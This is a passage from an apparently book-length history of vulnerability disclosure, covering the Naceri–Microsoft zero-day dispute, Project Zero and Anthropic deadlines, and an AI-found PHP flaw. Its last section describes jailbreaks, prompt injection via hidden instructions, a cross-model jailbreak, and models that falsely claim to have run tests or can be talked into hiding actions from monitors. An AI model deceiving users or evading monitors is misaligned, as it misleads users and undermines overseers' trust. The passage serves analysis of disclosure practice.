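Journalists write about eight of the ten angry publications because they are newsworthy. One of the 50 frightened researchers eventually tells their story, and two of the satisfied ones write blog posts thanking the vendor. Eight of these 11 public accounts (73%) are therefore about a researcher who lost patience and published, although only 1% of the researchers did that.

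The record is also wrong about the causes. Nine of the 11 accounts describe a failure of private reporting, and in eight of those nine the stated cause is an unresponsive vendor. But private reporting failed for 60 people, and for 50 of them the cause was fear of a lawsuit. A survey of people who had submitted a report wouldn't correct the mistake, because it would reach the 940 and the other ten but none of the 50, who never submitted one. HackerOne can learn about some withheld flaws because real researchers find more than one, but the bias is in the same direction. A vendor that relied on the news or on such a survey would hire more people to answer its email, but a promise not to sue would have brought in five times as many of the missing reports.

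## 2021 to 2026: one researcher's dispute with Microsoft

The surveys suggest researchers who publish a flaw before there is a fix have usually lost patience with a vendor that ignored them. The most prominent dispute of 2026 at first seemed to fit this pattern. In April, a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse began publishing Windows flaws without warning, along with working exploit code, and blamed Microsoft's treatment of him. In September, he gave his name as Abdelhamid Naceri and said Microsoft had dismissed him from its security response centre.

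The identification appears sound. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) and *Ex-MS-Angestellter aus Deutschland* (WinFuture, 2026) both describe him as a former Microsoft employee in Germany. Born, a German blogger who had covered the releases since April, wrote in *Identität des Sicherheitsforschers Nightmare Eclipse gelüftet?* (2026) that the name and background matched what he already knew. It is much harder to establish what happened between Naceri and Microsoft, because most of the public evidence comes from Naceri.

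### Reporter, then employee

Naceri had been reporting flaws privately for years. According to Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days* (2026), the Zero Day Initiative had credited him since 2020. The initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and passes them on to vendors. Naceri's reports included a way to bypass the Windows lock screen, and in 2022 the initiative published a detailed account of one of his techniques.

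But he didn't always wait for a fix. In November 2021, while studying the patch for a Windows flaw he had reported, he found a more powerful variant. He published it with working code to protest Microsoft's reduced bounties.

Microsoft hired him anyway. By his account, he worked for the company in Britain for two years, then joined the response centre's Vulnerabilities and Mitigations team at its German business. Judging by these dates, he started in 2022, probably within a year of publishing the Windows flaw. Hiring a skilled critic was sensible, and it gave him a salary for work he had previously done for bounties.

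### The dismissal

Naceri told his side of the story in a thread on X, which Burnel summarises. In September 2024 a meeting with Tom Gallagher, the response centre's vice president of engineering, appeared in Naceri's calendar. At the meeting, which a personnel manager also attended, he learned that Microsoft was going to dismiss him for harming its customers, but nobody told him what he had done.

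Gallagher was slightly more specific in an email of 20 September, writing that the security team feared Naceri had endangered Microsoft and its users by telling outsiders about a vulnerability. He also mentioned a loss of trust and a "mutual separation". Naceri says Microsoft never told him who the outsiders were or when he was supposed to have contacted them. He also says Gallagher later told him he was banned from Microsoft and would get a bad reference if he asked for one.

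Microsoft first offered Naceri €20,000 to leave. Its lawyer raised this to €27,000, stressing that he had been with the German company for only six months, which left out his time in Britain. The final offer was €55,000, a year's salary and help finding another job. Naceri refused it, which he now considers a mistake. Microsoft's formal dismissal letter was dated 3 March 2025.

He challenged the dismissal in the labour court in Cologne. By his account, Microsoft still gave no details of the flaw he had supposedly leaked, and argued instead that he hadn't been entitled to work in Germany. The court eventually accepted that his visa and residence papers mentioned Microsoft, but it upheld the dismissal and he won almost nothing. He says all he had asked for was to stay in Germany. He also says the case cost more than $200,000 and took roughly two years. If he is counting from the meeting in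 September 2024, the case was probably still open when he released the first exploit.

The ruling weakens his claim that Microsoft dismissed him "for no reason", but it doesn't show that he leaked anything, since by his account the court never heard what the alleged leak was. If Naceri passed a flaw to outsiders while he worked at the response centre, he had broken the company's confidentiality before this dispute began. If he didn't, Microsoft dismissed him over a suspicion it never explained. Microsoft had not publicly responded when Burnel wrote about the thread in mid-September.

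### From BlueHammer to SignDrop

Between 2 April and 10 November 2026, Naceri released at least 13 exploits for Microsoft products. Burnel lists ten, up to 8 September. Ferreira (2026) adds GreatXML in *Microsoft's bug-hunting nemesis extends vendetta with more zero-day attacks*. Kovacs reports another exploit for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. SignDrop followed in November.

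| Month in 2026 | Releases | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April | BlueHammer (2 April), RedSun, UnDefend | Attackers used all three; Microsoft patched BlueHammer on 14 April |
| May | YellowKey, GreenPlasma, MiniPlasma | No patches or confirmed attacks by late May |
| June | RoguePlanet (9 June), GreatXML | Microsoft patched RoguePlanet on 19 July |
| July | LegacyHive (14 July) | No patch existed at release |
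| August | ShieldBreak (11 August) | Microsoft released fixes on 3 September |
| September | ShieldCrash (8 September), another Defender exploit | Naceri called ShieldCrash proof that the ShieldBreak fix was incomplete |
| November | SignDrop (10 November) | No patch by 18 November |

Most of these flaws let an attacker who already has limited access to a PC take full control of it, which can turn a minor infection into a serious one. YellowKey instead gets past BitLocker, the Windows feature that encrypts a computer's disk.

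Users were harmed. Microsoft confirmed in its advisories that attackers had used BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend in live intrusions, The Record reported, and CISA added all three to its catalogue of flaws under attack. In mid-September they were still the only three of Burnel's ten in the catalogue, although attacks using the others may have gone unnoticed. BlueHammer was public for 12 days before the patch. Naceri had posted the code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and users of the site made more than 400 copies in those 12 days.

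From June, Naceri lengthened the wait for a patch by publishing flaws just after Microsoft's monthly security updates. Microsoft issues most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday, so a flaw published just afterwards has to wait four or five weeks for the next regular update unless Microsoft releases a special fix. *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (Constantin, 2026) reported that RoguePlanet appeared within hours of June's update, which contained a record 200 fixes. July's update was bigger still, and LegacyHive appeared about half an hour after it, according to Clubic's *Nightmare Eclipse récidive* (2026). It is hard to see how this timing could have protected anyone.

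Two of the releases support a fair technical complaint. Naceri presented ShieldBreak as a way round Microsoft's patch for RoguePlanet, and ShieldCrash as a way round its patch for ShieldBreak. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft acknowledged ShieldBreak three days after its release and gave it a separate CVE number. If Naceri was also right about ShieldCrash, Microsoft had twice failed to fix the problem completely. If he and Microsoft had still been talking, he might have tested the patches before release and caught both mistakes.

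SignDrop's effects are less clear. Microsoft said that it was investigating, that it had seen no attacks and that Defender already blocked the exploit, according to TechSpot's *New Windows zero-day turns Microsoft's own security fix into a path*. TechSpot didn't expect a patch before 8 December unless Microsoft hurried. Fernandez (2026) noted in *SignDrop Windows* that the flaw had neither a patch nor a CVE number by 18 November.

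### Had he reported BlueHammer first?

If Naceri had told Microsoft about BlueHammer and got nowhere, his case would resemble those of Vasily Kravets and Denis Tokarev. Accounts differ on whether that happened. Windows Central's *Microsoft fired the skilled people, leaving flowchart followers* inferred from his comments that he had tried the response centre first and become fed up, but admitted this was almost impossible to confirm. Will Dormann, an analyst at the security firm Tharros who had tested the exploit, was also guessing when he said he wouldn't be surprised if Microsoft had closed the case because the reporter refused to send a video.

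Microsoft said on 27 May that nobody had given it details of the flaws before their release. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* also said that Naceri had not reported the flaws, and that they were released after what appeared to be a disagreement during a disclosure.

Microsoft's version is probably right. In the April comments that Windows Central quotes, Naceri doesn't mention a report of BlueHammer. He wrote that Microsoft "knew this was going to happen", and sarcastically thanked the response centre's leadership and Tom Gallagher by name. By his account, Gallagher is also the manager who told him he was going to lose his job, so the remarks fit the dismissal at least as well as they fit a mishandled report, which was the natural reading at the time.

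In signed blog posts that spring, Naceri also accused Microsoft of deleting his account at the response centre, withholding bounty payments and removing his name from at least one advisory. The Record noted that nobody had verified the details. SecurityWeek did report that Microsoft had disabled his account on its reporting portal, but it gave no date, so it is unclear whether Microsoft made private reporting harder for him before April or was reacting to the releases.

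In September he gave a different explanation. "They fired me for no reason, it was never about the bounties," he wrote, and he described the releases as a protest on behalf of other employees whom Microsoft had laid off without explanation. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint about withheld payments. In the spring he may have left out the dismissal because it would have identified him, and instead used complaints that any outside researcher might have made.

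Still, money seems to have mattered less to him by 2026 than in 2021. He had turned down a substantial settlement, and he said that he could have made "insane cash" by selling one of the flaws but that no amount of money would stop him. The dismissal explains the releases better than a bounty dispute does, and much better than an ignored report of BlueHammer, for which there is no direct evidence.

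### Microsoft mentions its Digital Crimes Unit

Microsoft had reason to be angry. Before it said anything publicly about the campaign, Naceri had promised another release on 14 July, that month's Patch Tuesday, and warned the company that he would "make sure your bones are shattered that day". He released LegacyHive on that date. GitHub had already removed his account around 23 May.

In its statement four days later, Microsoft said it was "never justifiable" to release working code for unpatched flaws without coordination. It then described its work against attackers who look for such flaws, and said its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings legal cases over cybercrime, would keep pursuing "these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". Read strictly, this meant attackers and their helpers, but Microsoft had just said that Naceri's releases put code into the hands of bad actors,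 so "those that enable" them could easily include him.

The Record thought Microsoft had stopped short of a direct threat. Notebookcheck's *Microsoft faces security community backlash over Nightmare Eclipse* described the statement as a public threat to pursue criminal charges, which goes further than the wording did. Many researchers nevertheless took the statement as such a threat. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, accused Microsoft of trying to "weaponize" its law enforcement contacts against people who publish zero-days. Katie Moussouris objected to the phrase "responsibly disclosed", writing that vendors use such language only when they want to call someone irresponsible.

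Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, allowed that Naceri, Microsoft or both might have been unreasonable, but thought Microsoft, as the world's largest software vendor, had to be "the adult in the room". He thought that deleting Naceri's code and talking about criminal investigations had done damage well beyond one researcher. This seems the fairest of the criticisms, since it doesn't depend on whether Naceri's grievance was justified.

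On 1 June Microsoft clarified that it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research". It said it would work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and engaged in malicious activity that caused real harm to customers. This probably reassured most researchers, but it left some doubt about whether the assurance covered people in Naceri's position. Microsoft had already said that his kind of publication had real-world consequences, and it did not explain when publication becomes malicious. Naceri replied by suggesting that the company had taken legal action against him over the disclosures.

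Microsoft said in May that it welcomed submissions from anyone, "regardless of past interactions or reputation", and made much the same promise in June. Yet it had disabled Naceri's account on its portal for submitting reports. A vendor may have good reasons to disable the account of someone who has threatened it. But if it still wants his reports, it needs to give him another way to send them, perhaps through a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

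Removing his accounts didn't keep his code off the internet. According to *Dinner With a Threat Actor*, a post by onyxdigital on a personal blog, the rival site GitLab also removed him in late May, but he returned in early June as MSNightmare. In November he published SignDrop on GitHub again. Microsoft's statement did not provoke all the later releases, since he had already announced the July one before it, but there is no sign that the statement deterred him either.

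### The same complaints from people with other histories

Several of Naceri's allegations are harder to dismiss because other people have made similar ones. The Record lists three, including these two. In 2023 the chief executive of the security company Tenable alleged that Microsoft's customers were "deliberately kept in the dark" about a flaw in its cloud service, Azure, that went unpatched for months. In 2024 the Zero Day Initiative complained that it had reported a flaw attackers were already exploiting, and that Microsoft had patched it without acknowledging the initiative's work.

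Haifei Li, a researcher at the security company Check Point, said that Microsoft did not tell him it had fixed a flaw he reported. He added that coordinated disclosure "can't be just one-sided". After Microsoft's statement in May, other researchers, including Gabriel Landau, publicly complained about how the response centre handled reports, according to onyxdigital.

One possible cause is staff cuts. Dormann said that the response centre used to be "quite excellent to work with", but that Microsoft had dismissed skilled people to save money and left "flowchart followers" in their place. He was describing his impression from outside and gave no staff numbers. The staff may instead, or also, have had too much to do, given the record numbers of fixes in June and July.

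Tenable, Trend Micro and Check Point all sell security products and compete with Microsoft, so their complaints call for some caution. But the complaints are specific and concern the same failures of communication and credit that Naceri alleged. They make his claims about missing credit and unanswered messages more plausible, though they don't confirm his account of the dismissal.

The complainants also reacted differently from Naceri. Tenable's chief executive posted on LinkedIn, and the Zero Day Initiative criticised Microsoft publicly. Their customers use Windows, and they will have more flaws to report to Microsoft, so complaining publicly served them better than publishing an exploit would have. Their complaints also got attention because of who they were. Naceri had no employer to speak for him, couldn't find a job and believed that Microsoft had banned him. The prospect of a better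 relationship with the vendor is unlikely to sway a researcher with so little to lose.

### CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast

Naceri also released exploits for other companies' products, which a grudge against Microsoft doesn't explain. In late August he published one for a Kaspersky security product, and Kaspersky patched the flaw on 31 August. In September he published three more within days of each other, for products from Avast, CrowdStrike and Nvidia, according to SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*.

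Avast's owner, Gen, said it had fixed the flaw. CrowdStrike told customers to switch off one setting while it investigated, and Nvidia said it was looking into the matter. Beaumont, who had criticised Microsoft's statement in May, confirmed that the Kaspersky, Avast and CrowdStrike exploits worked. Naceri wrote that he hadn't looked deeply into the Nvidia flaw, but would be happy to see someone else turn it into a full exploit.

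None of these companies had dismissed Naceri from the response centre, and his account of the dispute with Microsoft gives no reason to punish their customers. The Chaos Computer Club stopped reporting flaws privately only to the CDU, after the party's criminal complaint, but Naceri seems to have given up private reporting altogether. Perhaps his work on Defender had taught him how to find similar flaws in rival security products, and he no longer saw a reason to keep them to himself. He may also have come to enjoy the attention, or hoped that an employer would notice him. There isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

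The case is therefore weak evidence about independent researchers in general. Naceri wasn't independent when the decisive quarrel began, and he doesn't appear to have offered Microsoft the flaws he later published. Faster triage or larger bounties might have prevented his protest in 2021, but probably not the releases of 2026. A clear explanation of what he was supposed to have leaked, or help with staying in Germany, might have been more likely to prevent those.

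### Flaws handed over in support

During the campaign, other researchers began giving Naceri flaws they had found, free of charge, according to onyxdigital. The first was Bitskrieg, a way to bypass BitLocker and a Windows start-up protection called Secure Boot. The news outlet International Cyber Digest called the gift a show of support and a reaction to how Microsoft treats researchers.

This is thin evidence. Onyxdigital was repeating the outlet's report, and in its own post it questioned how close the outlet had become to its source. One of the outlet's writers had taken Naceri to dinner and come away believing that Microsoft "really screwed him over". Naceri replied that the dinner was "random". The number of donors and their reasons are not public, and some donors may have had their own disputes with Microsoft.

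But an anonymous group set a precedent in 2010 when it published a Windows flaw over Microsoft's treatment of Tavis Ormandy. HackerOne's 2024 survey also suggests that one researcher's bad experience can deter others. By May 2026, Microsoft could probably have done little to get another report from Naceri. The person who found Bitskrieg might still have sent it to the response centre, but gave it to Naceri instead.

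## 2014 to 2026: publication deadlines and the flood of bugs found with AI

Abdelhamid Naceri timed his releases so that Microsoft's customers would wait as long as possible for a patch. A researcher who uses a disclosure deadline gives up the choice of when to publish by naming the date in the first message to the vendor, before anyone has a grievance. The vendor knows what will happen if it delays, and the researcher doesn't have to judge whether its latest excuse is honest.

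A fixed date would have spared MrBruh months of bargaining with AMD, but it doesn't give anyone credit, payment or protection from a lawsuit. It does address silence and delay, which the surveys suggest most often drive researchers to publish.

### Google stops waiting

For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let vendors choose when the details of a bug would be published. By Project Zero's account, many fixes took over six months and some never came. When Google set up Project Zero in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a bug before publishing the details.

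By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 of the flaws Project Zero had reported, 85% of them within 90 days (Google, 2015). Among the 73 of these reported since 1 October 2014, the figure was 95%. The second figure is flattering because it leaves out flaws that were still open, and all the flaws reported in that period were at most four and a half months old.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws with a 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. It reports that 96.9% were fixed under deadline, which includes the grace period. Vendors were no more likely to meet the original 90 days than at the start, but they fixed 80% of the flaws that missed it within the next two weeks. That is hard to explain unless vendors were working to the deadline.

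The team several times changed when it published the details of patched flaws. From January 2020 it waited the full 90 days by default, even if the vendor had fixed the flaw early, according to Security Magazine. A year later Willis (2021) announced the rule that gave users 30 days to install a timely patch before the team published the details.

Google rarely extended its deadlines. When Project Zero last published a count, in July 2025, Google had done so in 10 of 2,103 cases, on five occasions. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of modern processors. Four of the ten cases involved flaws that attackers were already using, for which the normal deadline is seven days. This consistency matters because a vendor that expects an extension has little reason to hurry.

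In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Each announcement named the vendor and the product and gave the deadline, but no technical details. Willis explained that the team wanted to help companies that build other firms' code into their own products, because these companies were often slow to adopt existing fixes. He expected the announcements to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws but give no real help to attackers. They also make it harder for a vendor to deny that it was told about a flaw.

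### Does publication speed up patches?

Project Zero credits its deadline policy with one vendor responding 40% faster over seven years and another issuing updates twice as often. It does not compare these vendors with any that faced no deadline, and its reports come from Google. It also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that carried no deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from delaying reports by researchers with less famous employers.

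*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence. It combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how a vendor's chance of releasing a patch changed once a flaw became public. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies selling closed software.

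Gene Spafford had objected in 1994 that publishing a flaw did not necessarily cause the patch that followed. The study can't rule this out completely, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. But it compares many flaws and allows for differences such as severity, so it is much stronger evidence than the anecdotes Spafford was criticising.

Publishing a flaw can bring a faster patch, but it also informs attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on flaws that were secret, public but unpatched, or public and patched. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attackers seem to have learned from the patches, as Marc Maiffret of eEye had said in 2001 that they could.

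Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually cover only one of the flaws that an attacker must chain together, and building the rest of the chain takes skill and time. Anyone able to do that could probably find another flaw to use in place of the published one. This argument was reasonable when building an exploit was difficult and slow.

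### The odds of a second finder

Waiting for a patch is safe only while nobody else finds the flaw. Suppose other people find it at a steady average rate of λ times a year. Divide the wait into many short intervals, in each of which there is a small chance that somebody finds it. Multiplying together the chances that nobody does gives exp(−λt) for a wait of t years. The chance that a second party finds the flaw within that time is therefore:

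P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

Published estimates of the rediscovery rate differ widely. In the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports among about 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phones, and estimated the rate at 15% to 20% a year.

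The two studies measured different things. RAND could count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public, so it missed attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues studied popular products that many people were examining at once. Neither figure measures how likely the second finder is to be malicious.

The table converts both estimates into the chance of rediscovery during a 30-, 60- or 90-day wait. The last row uses an invented rate of two rediscoveries a year to show what would happen if AI made rediscovery common.

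| Yearly rate (λ) | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 (RAND, 5.7% a year) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.16 to 0.22 (Herr and colleagues, 15% to 20% a year) | 1.3% to 1.8% | 2.6% to 3.6% | 3.9% to 5.4% |
| 2 (illustrative) | 15% | 28% | 39% |

At RAND's rate, cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk that another party learns of the flaw by about one percentage point, which is hardly worth rushing a patch for. At a rate of 2 a year, it lowers the risk by 24 points. But the benefit depends on the vendor patching faster. If the vendor still has no patch on day 30, publication lets everyone learn of a flaw that one other party might have known about.

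The steady rate is a simplification. In the Android data, second finders had found 13.9% of flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90. At that pace the formula predicts about 26% by day 120, but the actual figure was just over 21%. Rediscoveries seem to cluster, probably because researchers look at the same code at the same time with the same tools.

A recent example is a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave data half-finished and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. A PHP developer noticed the first signs in 2024. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI each reported the same underlying problem, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security company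 Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.

Then, on 16 October, the software distributor Chainguard found it overnight by giving an AI model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) attributes this account to Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. One of the original researchers had told Chainguard that day that something was coming in PHP, so the discovery wasn't fully independent, but it suggests that a hint may now be enough to find a flaw.

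### Sixty days, then thirty

Project Zero had reached a similar view by 13 November 2026, when it stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a patch to publish details. Under its new policy, "Full X", it publishes them X days after reporting a flaw. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich wrote that AI helps attackers find flaws sooner and makes several parties more likely to find the same one. It also lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so in her view withholding details after a patch creates a false sense of secrecy.

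Another reason was that the team could no longer negotiate over each flaw, because it was finding several a week in products where it had once found a few a year. It therefore abolished the grace period and stopped making publication depend on whether the vendor had fixed the flaw. It will still treat flaws under attack differently, publish early if the vendor asks or the details are already out, and consider exceptions for rare cases like Spectre.

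The new rule gives vendors another reason to patch early, because each day they save gives users an extra day to update before publication. Under the old rule, users had 30 days whether the vendor patched on day 10 or day 80. Under Full 90, they have 80 days if the patch comes on day 10, but only 10 if it comes on day 80. Under Full 30, vendors will have very few days to save.

Three days after Project Zero, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the flaws it finds in other people's software. From January 2027 it will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90 for both. It gave much the same reason, that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic said it was seeing more rediscovery but published no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate is closer to RAND's or to the one in the last row of the table.

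The two policies differ on important points. Anthropic sets its deadline by severity, which Silvanovich considers a poor guide. Anthropic will also withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, a kind of delay Project Zero has just abandoned as meaningless. Silvanovich is probably right about skilled attackers, but less skilled ones may still need the write-up.

Anthropic hadn't enforced its old deadline consistently either. It was holding unpublished reports of serious flaws that were past their 90 days, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Vendors may reasonably wonder how strictly Anthropic will enforce the new deadline.

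### Exploitarium

Publication deadlines can't help when the finder never contacts the vendor. On 27 June 2026, somebody using the name bikini posted about 15 exploits for unpatched flaws in a GitHub collection called Exploitarium, which grew to more than 30 within days. The exploits targeted open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the VLC media player, 7-Zip and PHP. Bikini used OpenAI's models to automate fuzzing, a method that feeds a program random or malformed data until something breaks.

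Bikini had no obvious grudge. In an interview for *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), Bikini confirmed not telling any of the maintainers, despite having been through coordinated disclosure before. Bikini said publishing live exploits was "the best way for people to learn and become allured into the field". Bikini considered write-ups of old flaws less interesting, and readers had to install outdated software to try them. Bikini also invited others to apply for the CVE numbers.

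This is a weak reason for putting users at risk, since students could have had the same exploits a few weeks later, after the patches. The release also did harm, because attackers were soon using at least two of the flaws, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026), although others turned out to be minor. The worst, rated 9.2 out of 10, was in libssh2, a library that programs use to make secure connections. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had reported the same flaw to VulnCheck, which published it through the usual channels and credited him. Bikini's release therefore also shows that a researcher who finds a flaw may now know little about it that others don't.

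None of the usual explanations for abandoning coordinated disclosure fits this case, because nobody had ignored, threatened or underpaid bikini over these flaws. A person using AI can now find dozens of flaws quickly, while reporting them still means writing to a dozen or more projects, answering their questions and waiting. Bikini didn't mention this burden, but others with many findings and no particular loyalty to the process will surely notice it.

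### Six hours early

In the coordinated disclosure of the PHP flaw and a related one, close to 100 vendors prepared updates in secret for a joint release on 22 October. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports so widely, because it has seen embargoes cause leaks and slow patches. If each of 100 parties has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

This one began to fail on 20 October, when the flaws' CVE numbers started circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people develop their own exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. At 07:41 that morning, Chainguard published builds containing the fix, so anyone could study it while most PHP users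 were still waiting for the release.

Lorenc defended the decision, saying that the flaw was easy to find, news of it was already out and other security vendors had confirmed attacks. He said that Chainguard had made the builds available to everyone and had told the group immediately. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that people had only been probing for the flaw and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team.

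*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which gives Lorenc some support. But the PHP team knew of no working exploit at the time of release. CERT/CC considers an embargo over once attackers are using a flaw, and failed attempts don't clearly meet that test. Barnes sensibly points out that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first sign of probing would never last. Chainguard gained about six hours, which seems too little to justify going ahead of everyone else.

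Others see a commercial motive behind such breaches. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) accuses security companies of accepting advance warnings and then racing each other for headlines. Space Rogue, a former member of L0pht who works for the security firm Semgrep, wrote the post in November after another firm had published details of a different flaw about six hours early, before the vendor's patch. The post doesn't name the firm or give evidence of its motive, and Semgrep competes for the same customers. But the incentive is real, since the first company to explain a famous flaw gets the attention.

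Space Rogue has supported full disclosure for decades and still thinks it is right to publish when a vendor refuses to act. A firm that dislikes an embargo can decline it or set its own deadline, but it shouldn't promise silence in exchange for early access and then break the promise. This distinction is useful because a researcher who publishes on an announced date hasn't deceived anyone.

Publicity also brought more trouble for PHP. According to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026), somebody disclosed another serious flaw two days after the October patches, and the project was still preparing the fix on 19 November.

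### Who has to meet the deadline

Shorter deadlines are hardest on the people who maintain free software, many of them in their spare time. Anthropic admits that its new timelines may put more pressure on them. It promises to include a patch with its reports where possible, agree on a pace before sending one project a large batch, and allow more time for software that is hard to update. Bikini's targets received no patches, agreed pace or extra time.

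The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised two further problems. A strict deadline may push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before worse ones reported by others, and a vendor that can't meet the date may stop trying. Project Zero took these objections seriously enough to phase in the change, but a project with two volunteers may not have more of them by 2028.

PHP's experience supports both sides. After the first signs of a problem in 2024, its security team argued for months over how to fix it without breaking other software. Nobody had shown that an attacker could exploit it, no outsider had set a publication deadline, and the work kept stalling. The PHP Foundation calls this a structural failure. A deadline might well have forced a decision.

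Once Calif and OpenAI had shown how serious the flaw was, the foundation made it the top priority. Its paid staff eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, but the patch still came out 71 days after the reports. Calif and OpenAI were right to wait, because a 30-day deadline would have put the details online on 10 September and a 60-day deadline on 10 October, both before a fix was available.

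Most projects have much less help than that. PHP's security team is a small mix of volunteers and paid developers (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*), and since July it had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers of smaller projects to send a short reply quickly, even if they have nothing to report, and to promise only dates they can keep. This advice would have prevented many of the disputes of the past thirty years. But a volunteer who follows it may still need five weeks for a difficult fix, and from 2028 Project Zero will publish after 30 days, with no grace period.

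## 2023 to 2026: how AI companies receive reports of model flaws

Researchers who set a disclosure deadline assume that the vendor can release a patch before that date, but the developer of an AI model often can't. A model flaw is an undesired behaviour of a model or of the safeguards around it, and the developer may make it rarer without removing it. Most big AI companies pay outsiders for reporting conventional security bugs in their products but exclude most model flaws from their public bounties.

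### How a model flaw differs from a bug

AMD could fix MrBruh's bug by changing a few web addresses and adding a check. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its developer has trained it to refuse, has no such simple fix. The developer can retrain the model or add a classifier (a second AI system that blocks dangerous requests), but a reworded version may still get through. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible".

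Model flaws are also harder to reproduce, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that in 1% of conversations, a model falsely tells the user that it has checked its work. An employee who tries the reporter's prompt ten times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the false statement, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. Yet over a million such conversations, users would see it about 10,000 times.

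People also disagree about how serious a model flaw is. In 2026 Anthropic noted that there was no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0, regardless of the other three factors.

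Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The last part of the score measures how easy a jailbreak is to find. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can get none. A researcher who reports privately may therefore receive a lower severity rating than one who posts the same jailbreak online. Anthropic's reasoning is sound, since public jailbreaks are more dangerous, but the researcher may conclude that publicity is the way to get attention.

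One flaw can affect several companies' models. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard found that a prompt that had made OpenAI's ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, the model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Conventional software products can also share flaws, usually because they contain the same code or follow the same standard. Two companies' AI models can share a flaw without sharing any code, so neither company can easily tell who else to warn.

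### Flaws that help attackers, and findings that don't

The usual reason to keep a flaw private is that attackers could use the details. This applies to a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, and to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent (a model that acts on a user's behalf) to follow.

It applies much less to a finding that a model deceives its users, flatters them or behaves better when it appears to be under test. Knowing that a coding agent sometimes claims to have run tests when it hasn't is of little use to an attacker, but it lets the agent's users know to check its work. Some cases fall in between. The finding that a model can be talked into hiding its actions from the people monitoring it informs the public, but the method could help somebody misuse the model.

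### What the companies will pay for

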